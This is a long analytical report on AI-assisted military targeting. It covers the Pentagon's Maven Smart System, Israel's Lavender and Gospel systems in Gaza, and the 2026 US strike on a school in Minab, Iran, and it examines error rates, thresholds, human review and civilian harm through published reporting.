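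After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps began using Maven in a real war. By May it was regularly sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", packages that often gave a potential target's elevation, the time of the sighting and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus explains that the euphemism was meant to avoid implying that the United States was taking part in the war. With Maven's help, the corps shared as many as 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Manson told Democracy Now! of one case in which Ukrainian forces hit a target 18 minutes after hearing of it. The Americans had identified it as a mobile missile launcher.

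Maven's users were applying it to a new function in new conditions, and they learned how well it worked by using it. Donahue, who commanded the corps, later said that Ukraine "became our laboratory". The clearest published accuracy figures come from Bloomberg, as cited by the Kyiv Independent. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

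These figures cover only tanks, and they lack a matching false-alarm rate, so they cannot show how often a detection was correct. They are also out of date, because the developers update the software every few months. The lower figure in snow is still relevant, since Maven's first data came largely from the campaign against Islamic State in the Middle East.

Probasco describes how the corps' soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. At other times, operators switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. This is the best public evidence that human review of Maven could work, though it depended on experienced users with the suppliers' engineers beside them.

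### How the platform works

The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The platform first gathers data. According to Manson, US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, connected 179 data feeds to it in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data now includes radar, infrared sensors, mobile-phone locations and social media, according to Toh and Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026). The number of feeds is a fair measure of how far Maven has moved beyond drone video, but it doesn't show how reliable the feeds are.

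Computer-vision models then search the imagery and put a yellow box around each potential target. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. Detections appear as dots on a shared map, with details such as coordinates, elevation and whether the object is friendly. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, turned an object into a detection with three mouse clicks and moved it into a targeting workflow.

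Next, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other forces that could strike the target, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user selects one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. In the 18th Airborne Corps' version, the platform sends the request up the chain of command for approval.

Stanley said that this work once required eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Cukor has estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Combining the systems should leave more time for judgement, provided that commanders don't use the time saved to process more targets. It may also remove chances to catch errors, since each person who moved a detection by hand could have questioned it. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but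 it cites measurements only of speed, staffing and output.

Language models added further capabilities. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, although a dispute over military use has since led the Pentagon to look for alternatives. A user can ask the model questions in ordinary language, have it find patterns in thousands of detections, or get its help in developing courses of action. An anonymous official told Manson that such models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the gains multiply, a job that took 50 minutes would take one. This is one official's estimate, and it covers only speed.

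A language model can also make mistakes that an object detector cannot, such as proposing a plan that would widen a war. Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that some people in the Pentagon prompt the model to check that it won't escalate. Manson had heard that this worked rather well but thought it needed continual testing.

### From experiment to program of record

By 2024 US forces had used Maven's capabilities against targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, but the Maven Smart System had no permanent place in the defence budget. The project's computer-vision work had gained its own approved budget line in 2023, when the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and had taken over the work, made it a program of record. The Maven Smart System grew through contracts. A five-year deal in May 2024 allowed the Pentagon to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant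 commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war with Iran, Feinberg ordered officials to make the platform a program of record by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), he promised stable funding, "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. These are good reasons for the change, but every combatant command was already using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Feinberg also told officials to adjust the timetable if any step would delay delivery to the forces.

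The memo may have changed Maven's function as well as its funding. Feinberg described AI-enabled decision-making as the "cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) distinguished a platform that shares information from one that exercises command and control. The first proposes targets for people to review. With the second, forces could start "doing targeting off of it", which the official called "a big deal". The Pentagon declined to say whether Maven would become the centre of its network. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the move to a program of record as something Feinberg had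 directed.

Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. A mistake in a budget is less dangerous than one in a strike, but this wider use makes the platform harder to remove, especially since it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, as Stanley told Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

### What drove the growth

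Officials usually attribute Maven's expansion to demand from users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that Maven had about 50,000 users in January, before the Iran war, and had since passed 100,000. "Everybody wants this", Mazol said. The war was probably not the main reason for the growth, because Maven seems to have been growing at least as fast before it. CSIS puts the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025, so it rose about 2.5-fold in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after. These counts may not be comparable, because Manson gave a figure of more than 25,000 accounts as late as March 2026.

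Senior leaders who feared falling behind China kept Maven going until it was useful, despite little early demand from users. The first users in Somalia unplugged the software, and Probasco quotes a soldier saying of AI for artillery, "This s--- don't work." The war in Ukraine later gave Maven a reputation. Probasco told DefenseScoop that people like Maven and that it grew so quickly because it had so little structure. Probasco thinks this also left it without formal training.

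Palantir pushed too, sending engineers to work beside soldiers in exercises and on deployments. Probasco suspects that it wanted program-of-record status, which would be good for business. That interest is a reason to be careful with Palantir's numbers, though it doesn't mean the product is bad. Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, said that planning strikes on about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That would make each planner well over a thousand times as productive, a far larger gain than even the 20-for-2,000 comparison suggests.

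Secrecy does more to explain why there was so little argument over Maven's expansion than why the Pentagon expanded it. Senior Pentagon officials knew what Maven was becoming and often ordered the changes, so they can't have been misled about its scope. Outsiders knew much less. When DefenseScoop asked about the 2026 transition, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security. The former official found this unconvincing because the department was posting videos of its strikes online.

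Maven is only partly a case of function creep by Koops's definition. The major steps were deliberate, and the people in charge acknowledged them internally. But there was no public decision on the whole change from a tool for counting cars to one for planning strikes.

### Decision support or weapons system?

Officially, a person still makes the decisions. Probasco describes the Maven Smart System as decision support that lets operators work faster within the Army's accepted procedures. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop insisted that AI was not running the Iran war, and complained that Stanley's demonstration, "an extended Palantir commercial", had led people to think it was.

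Some officers who used Maven give a different impression. One described to Manson agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" Donahue fully agreed that Maven was a weapons system and expected that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

The two sides differ partly because Probasco is describing who has the authority to decide, while the officer is describing what it feels like to decide quickly. Rapid acceptance isn't necessarily careless, since a trained analyst can recognise a tank in a second. Public accounts of Maven give neither the officer's rejection rate nor the share of accepted detections that were wrong. But Donahue's description fits how Maven has developed better than Cukor's 2017 description does, because the platform now proposes both the target and the weapon, and the person's role has narrowed to approving or choosing among its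 suggestions.

The pace of US strikes in Iran adds to the concern but doesn't settle the question. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a school in Minab, and 13,000 in 38 days. That is about one every 86 seconds on the first day and an average of about 340 a day overall. Reviewers may have had more than 86 seconds for each target, because many teams can work at once and planners can prepare targets well before a war begins.

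### The case for expansion

Supporters of Maven argue that better intelligence saves lives. Manson writes that American forces have long had more firepower than knowledge of where to aim it. Cukor wanted AI to close that gap. The supporters' argument has some force, because analysts can't spot civilians in footage they never watch, and software can detect what trained screeners miss, as the example of the person hidden in the bushes shows.

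The stronger claims for Maven go beyond the evidence. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven's help, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later said that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. That is possible, but the software of the time struggled with much simpler tasks than judging whether the people in a car were dangerous. Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" and that the machine "can't be worse than a human". But Maven was worse than humans at identifying tanks, by the published figures, and computer labels helped cause friendly fire by Patriot batteries in 2003.

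Even if software makes targeting more accurate, it might not reduce the number of people killed by mistake. In a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 strikes where 2% hit the wrong target, there are 20 mistakes. If better software halves the error rate but makes it practical to carry out 3,000 strikes, there are 30. Kraus raises the concern that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to strike more often and in places where civilians are at risk. Mistaken deaths could also fall if commanders used the time saved to check each target more thoroughly.

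Finding out would require records of what Maven identified, what people approved and what was actually there. The Pentagon is now less able to do that work. Toh and Ayoub report that it has sharply cut its department-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk of civilian harm.

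## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza

Project Maven took about nine years to go from counting cars to planning strikes. According to Israeli intelligence officers, a system called Lavender went from an analyst's aid to a source of target lists about two weeks into the war in Gaza. The war began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting about 240.

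The Israeli military disputes much of this account, and most of the detail comes from anonymous sources who spoke to +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. In November 2023, the magazine's *A mass assassination factory* described Gospel, which proposes buildings to strike, based on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Five months later, its *Lavender* (2024) described the Lavender system, which assigns scores to people, based on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war.

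### What each system does

Nobody disputes that Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) exists or what it is broadly for. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says it combines data from separate sources and suggests objects, such as buildings, that are more likely to be linked to an armed group. An analyst is then supposed to investigate them. According to RUSI, a London defence think tank, the data includes drone footage, intercepted communications and the movements of individuals and crowds.

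Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military's AI-based targeting division had produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas the military had at times produced 50 a year. In November 2023 the IDF's spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". In a later article, the IDF said its tools cannot generate targets on their own. Both statements can be true if a person properly examines every suggestion, but the IDF's emphasis had shifted from the tools' speed to their limits.

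Lavender is more disputed. The officers told +972 Magazine that it rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a separate armed group. Its developers trained it on data about known operatives to find people with the same characteristics among Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks people officers have entered into it and sends an alert when they arrive at their family home.

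Two pieces of evidence support the officers' account of the scoring. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a machine that rates people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said. The magazine calls this a machine like Lavender, so it may not be Lavender itself. Later reporting in the NZ Herald, which also draws on people who worked with the systems, says Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to be a militant.

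### From senior commanders to junior members

Before the war, according to the officers, a "human target" was a senior operative whom the military could kill at home even with civilians nearby. To approve a target, an officer cross-checked the evidence of the person's role, found an address and worked out when the person was there. Officers could manage this for a few dozen names. After 7 October, the military made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so it didn't know who many of them were.

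Lavender supplied the names, and at first officers used it only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt its lists without asking why the software had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he then spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, to confirm that it was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone suggested a mistake. This check could not catch a man whom Lavender had marked wrongly, and B. said he had "zero added value as a human". He said Lavender often marked a man whose phone had come from a relative who was a real target.

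The army still used Lavender to find militants, but it used the system to target more people and gave its output more weight. The sample was a real test, and more than Patriot crews had before they relied on their computer in Iraq. But a 90% success rate also means a 10% error rate, and a second check would have had to find those errors, so the rate was an odd reason to drop the check.

The war may also have made Lavender's scores less accurate. In a guide to building such a machine, published under a pen name, the head of Unit 8200 had listed frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious. By late November 2023 the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza, and one officer said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. If Lavender used those features, much of the population would have looked more like militants for reasons unrelated to Hamas.

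Gospel's use expanded in a similar way. Former officers said that the military had not regularly marked junior members' homes for bombing in earlier operations, and that Gospel made it possible to do so on a large scale. Officers who had compiled older target files on high-rise buildings said that they had not worried about civilian deaths, because the military would empty a tower before striking it. That assumption no longer held in October 2023, when Israel destroyed at least two residential towers without warning, according to +972 Magazine. The magazine could only assume that these towers came from the older files.

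### Pressure for more targets

Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the head of the military, told the cabinet that Israeli aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) quotes an account of this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. By 10 November the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it had attacked between 100 and 120 a day.

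The officers describe the same pressure further down the ranks. A member of the targeting division said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. Another officer noticed that attacks had fallen and added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative. None of them mentions a fixed daily quota, but staff who expect to be judged on output have reason to generate more targets without one.

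In earlier wars, the bombing slowed when the air force ran out of targets. Officers said that in 2021, after ten days of striking 100 to 200 targets a day, it had nothing of military value left to hit. Software removed that limit because it could always propose another person or building to strike.

### How a lower threshold widens the reach

B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lavender's scores are secret, so the example below uses invented numbers. It assumes a population of one million that includes 20,000 militants.

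| Threshold | Militants flagged | Others flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 80 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 70% |
| 70 | 16,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 | 40% |

The code and each person's score are the same in every row. Moving the threshold from 90 to 80 doubles the list, but only half of the 10,000 people it adds are militants. Lowering it to 70 adds another 20,000 people, of whom 2,000 are militants. The list as a whole is therefore more accurate than its latest additions. An agency that tested the list at 90 and kept quoting that result at 70 would believe that one in ten people on the list was misidentified, when the actual figure was six in ten.

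If the military lowers the threshold because it has worked through the names above it, a person with a score of 75 could also become a target from one day to the next, without having done anything and without any new intelligence.

Officers could also widen the list by changing definitions. According to B., the number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and a broad definition brought in police and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the scientists had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. If so, Lavender had learned to treat some civilians' communication patterns as those of militants.

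The limit on civilian deaths was another threshold. Target files listed how many civilians a strike was likely to kill, and under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any target whose file listed five or fewer. B. said that the limit for a junior operative was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, and later rose again. At five, he said, attacks were difficult because whole families were often at home. Another source put the maximum at 20. Each increase allowed strikes on more homes, again with no change to the software.

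### What the reported figures imply

B. said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. If it was wrong about 10% of them, it misidentified about 3,700 people. Checking the whole list at 20 seconds per person would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

These figures are illustrations, not counts of people killed. The military did not strike everyone on the list, and the 10% comes from a sample that staff checked before the list reached its final size. Even if staff had drawn 300 names at random from the full 37,000, the margin of error would put the number misidentified between about 2,400 and 5,000. If they drew the sample when the threshold for listing someone was higher, the true number could be well above that range. By one description, the check was for affiliation with Hamas, and some affiliated people are civilians.

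Israel's estimate that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza is another reason to doubt the 10% error rate. If 90% of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were militants, the list included 33,300 militants. Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had missed hardly anyone. It seems more likely that the list was based on a broad definition of a militant, or that more than a tenth of its entries were wrong.

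Misidentification accounts for only part of the harm. Even when Lavender identified a man correctly, a strike on his home could kill his family, though the military might have wanted to kill only him. Three officers said that the army used unguided bombs on junior targets to save more expensive bombs, often destroying the whole house. In some cases, the target had already left.

A shortage of time does not fully explain the 20-second checks. B. handled dozens of targets a day, and 60 such checks take only 20 minutes. Checking all 37,000 targets for ten minutes each would have taken 200 people about four working days, and the targeting division had hundreds of staff. Ten minutes is far less than the old procedure required, but it would have left time to look at some evidence. One officer who defended the practice said a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower.

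### The military's reply

The IDF rejects the central claims. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the IDF says it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources to produce current information on members of armed groups, and says it is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

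In the procedure the IDF describes, a trained analyst identifies each target after an independent examination, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The analyst may not rely on Gospel or Lavender alone, however accurate they are. Before each attack, officers must weigh its expected military advantage against its expected harm to civilians, and they must assess attacks individually rather than by category. The IDF also says the tools reduce errors by giving analysts better access to existing intelligence.

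The IDF also says that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians and uses civilians as human shields. The officers who spoke to the magazine partly agreed, but they said the IDF routinely chose to strike junior members of the group in homes where there was no military activity. The IDF says most of its munitions are precision-guided and that aircraft systems calculate an accurate release point for the rest. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

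### Weighing the two accounts

Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged that the evidence suggests Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but said outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. One said that mass strikes on junior members lasted only a week or two, mainly because the army wanted to save bombs, whereas others said that the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and widened their use in the following weeks.

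Even so, the officers had direct experience, and several described their own conduct in ways that could expose them to prosecution. Not all of them criticized the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument for software, since human judgement was not at its best in October 2023, but it better supports using Lavender with careful review than with a 20-second check.

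*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), by a war crimes researcher, tries to reconcile the IDF's account with the officers'. Much of the conflict disappears on a close reading, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. In both accounts, an analyst formally identified each target. The IDF's phrase "not a list of confirmed operatives" is also compatible with the officers' account, in which the problem was that nobody had confirmed the names.

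The IDF denies trying to predict who is a militant, but the lecture and later reporting make that hard to accept. It also denies setting permitted civilian harm by category, whereas the officers describe a fixed limit for every junior operative. No public document settles that second point, though in the earlier Gospel investigation five sources independently described grades of permitted civilian deaths.

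The legal arguments follow the same division. The IDF holds that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, and one of the officers agreed that killing a Hamas soldier is clearly legitimate. If analysts verified each person and commanders weighed each strike, using a scoring tool would not make the attacks unlawful. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the tools relied on faulty data and risked breaching the laws of war. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, went further and found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

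If the officers' account of the review is accurate, the army broke its own rules as well as those its critics apply, since checking a man's voice is not an independent examination and a fixed limit on civilian deaths is not an individual assessment. Ben Daniel argues that even careful review would leave another problem, because the law applies to each attack separately and sets no limit on their combined effect. A thousand strikes that each killed five civilians could all be lawful, though together they would kill 5,000.

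Opacity probably also mattered inside the military. According to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from a human analyst or a machine. A commander reading such a report could not have known when to ask for another check. But opacity cannot explain the decision to adopt Lavender's lists, because the people who made that decision had seen the error rate. The best explanation is the policy of targeting every junior member, combined with the demand for more targets. Automation bias may have made the officers more willing to go along, but they said they were following instructions.

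The approval was too sudden and deliberate to count as function creep in Koops's sense. The day-to-day changes that followed fit that sense better. Relatively junior officers lowered thresholds and added names, and the officer who added 1,200 people only later saw it as a serious decision.

### New disclosures and supplier limits in 2025 and 2026

The largest new body of testimony came in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Over three years, Abraham and Szor interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on condition of anonymity. One said that in hundreds of cases he had known families were going about their lives at home and had cleared the strikes anyway. The film is not fully independent of the earlier reports, because Yuval Abraham also wrote the Lavender investigation and had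 already published some of the soldiers' testimony.

Abraham and Szor conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional and not a by-product of the war. A UN commission has described Israel's conduct in Gaza as genocide, a charge Israel rejects. If Abraham and Szor are right, describing Lavender mainly as a tool that exceeded its scope would be misleading, since it would have been doing what commanders wanted. Ben Daniel similarly argues that political leaders supplied the intent and AI the means. Radeljić's *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) adds that such systems spread responsibility among engineers, officers and politicians until nobody is fully responsible for a decision. The officers' testimony, however, suggests a simpler chain of command, in which identifiable people approved the lists and set the limits on civilian deaths.

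In January 2026, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000, close to the figures from Gaza's Health Ministry that the military had long disputed. This clarifies the scale of the killing, but only strike records could show Lavender's share of it, and outside bodies may never see those records. Sania and colleagues, who included Lavender among the six systems they studied, found that centralised systems under military or security control often escape formal oversight altogether. When the IDF updated its article in October 2026, it repeated that neither Lavender nor Gospel selects targets independently.

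Suppliers have imposed some limits. +972 Magazine reported in 2025 that Microsoft had withdrawn cloud services from Unit 8200. Losing storage may leave less surveillance data for scoring, but it does not control what threshold officers choose or how long they spend on each name. In October 2025 the magazine reported that Google and Amazon had agreed to tip Israel off if a foreign court demanded its data, which would make outside scrutiny harder. Israel's use of shared data systems has spread to other fronts. Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands an IDF technology unit, said in Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* that in the 2026 campaign against Iran "everyone is holding the same system with the same data", from headquarters to the pilot.

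## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the people they killed were children. US targeting data still identified the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Critics soon blamed AI because American forces were using Maven to plan their strikes. Evidence published since points mainly to an old database record and hurried commanders, but the role of software remains in dispute.

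### The strike and the death toll

Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, documented the attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school. Staff were already sending pupils home because the war had begun, but many parents had 30 minutes' notice or less and did not arrive in time. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who was in the yard with preschoolers, recalled that the first missile hit at about 11.16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor described a longer gap between strikes, during which the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents before a missile hit that room too. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes. In July, an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number of munitions as an unanswered question.

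The United States almost certainly fired the missiles. They were Tomahawks, which neither Iran nor Israel has, according to a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in March. A US military investigation reached the same conclusion in its preliminary findings, two officials said in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in late June he said, "I don't think it was us".

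Published death tolls vary more than the strength of the evidence would suggest. Airwars lists at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or under. The Intercept reported at least 175 deaths in March. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official toll from 168 to 156. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

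| Source | Date | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Intercept | March 2026 | at least 175 | most of the dead |
| Minab prosecutor | April 2026 | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | Summer 2026 | 182 | 168 |
| Airwars | October 2026 | at least 157 | 123 |

The Airwars figure is the most reliable, because its researchers look for independent sources for each name instead of accepting an official list. It is within one of the prosecutor's revised figure. The state media count of 168 children may misreport the earlier official toll of 168 people of all ages.

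### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside the naval compound. By late 2016 a wall divided the two and the school had its own entrances, and by 2017 satellite images showed a football pitch. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials said that at least some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but that the information never reached the main database used for targeting.

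One analyst had recorded them in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Commanders never received the note. Other staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but none updated its record.

The New York Times found that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. The imagery's age is not the whole explanation, because images from about 2019 would already have shown the wall and the football pitch. The description of the site was therefore older than the images. Newer imagery would have helped only if someone had examined it to check what the building was now.

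The target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Outdated target data was also a problem before Maven was used in targeting. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the data was 10 or 20 years old.

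The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied the outdated data that Central Command officers used, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Time (2026). Intelligence officers are supposed to verify old data with newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The databases also carried warnings. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

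Another safeguard was target vetting, an optional process in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. Either staff vetted the target and missed a playground, or they didn't vet it because someone decided or assumed that a list with known gaps was good enough.

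### How long a check would have taken

On the first day, US forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average, but each target could have been checked for longer than that because many analysts can work at once. If analysts had spent 30 minutes on each target, looking at a recent satellite image and searching public sources for the location, checking 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts.

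The analysts also did not have to check all the records that day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many of the targets were years old because the United States had compiled its list over decades. Five analysts starting in early February could have finished in two and a half working weeks. If the databases had marked 300 of the 1,000 records as out of date, checking only those would have taken 150 hours, or one shift for 19 analysts.

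The same standard would have been feasible later in the war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Spending half an hour on each would have taken 6,500 hours, or about 22 analysts working every day.

These calculations have limits. Half an hour may be too little for a building with no obvious markings, and a mobile missile launcher has to be checked when it appears. Trained people may also be scarce. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. But he saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. A naval base is also a fixed target, so it can be checked in advance.

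A half-hour check would probably have found the school. It had a website, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in a set of Iranian business listings. The hurry seems to have come more from the political timetable than from any technical limit. Officials told Bloomberg that Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets.

### What part AI played

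Reporters' sources disagree about whether AI contributed to the strike. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the humans who gather intelligence and build target lists were to blame. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more information than human analysts. In September, Bloomberg's sources listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as one of the causes, along with outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site and compressed timelines.

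In the New York Times's March report on the preliminary inquiry, which appeared in The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, officials said investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. The report left the question open. It also said that Anthropic's model Claude does not create targets directly, but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder goes further, reporting that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be accurate if the model mostly selected and ranked sites that were already on file.

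Albergotti's account explains how target lists normally work better than it explains what happened with this target. Much of it describes what "would have" happened under common practice. For example, reviewers would have looked at the site in the last 24 to 48 hours and sent anything odd for comparison by computer vision. Nobody could say whether reviewers had requested that comparison. This makes it hard to assess the claim that AI would have avoided the mistake, since American forces had the software and the school was hit anyway.

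Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry, but "heavy reliance" could describe different failures. Maven may have recommended the site, staff may have assumed its data was current, or planners may have skipped manual checks because the platform had already combined the evidence. If Maven did recommend the school, the recommendation would have rested on an error that people had left in the database for years. It would still matter, because it could have moved the site from a long list of possible targets to the list for the first day.

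The two accounts are compatible, since bad records explain why the school looked like a target and trust in software may explain why nobody rechecked it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence at Minab, and that the larger danger is that such systems amplify an organisation's existing failures.

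AI could also have contributed without any error or misplaced trust, by making a longer target list practical. The Nightly reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on missiles and on other countries. A planning staff that could handle only 200 targets on the first day might have left out a minor naval compound, while one that could handle 1,000 would reach lower-priority sites that analysts had studied less. This resembles what Israeli officers said about junior militants in Gaza, but no published report shows how the Minab site ranked.

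Maven's logs could probably settle much of this, since they should show whether the platform suggested the site, what the operator saw on the screen, and whether the warning about old data appeared there. In a March letter quoted by the news site Common Dreams, more than 120 Democratic members of the House asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had then verified it.

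### Whether anything exceeded its scope

The clearest case of use beyond scope at Minab was the target record, and it did not require AI. An old entry can be good enough for a standing list of places that might matter in a war, provided that somebody verifies it before a strike. Warnings in the databases indicated that the entry needed this check. Commanders approved the strike without resolving those warnings, and so relied on the record more than was justified.

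It is plausible but unproven that Maven was used beyond its designed scope. Strike planning was an accepted use of the platform by February 2026, so its purpose had not changed. However, Albergotti reports that military AI is mostly designed to help identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones the military has already identified. Software that finds vehicles in an image cannot detect that an office beside a naval base has become a classroom unless someone gives it that task and suitable data. If staff took a site's presence in Maven as proof that someone had verified it, they were relying on the platform for a check it had not done.

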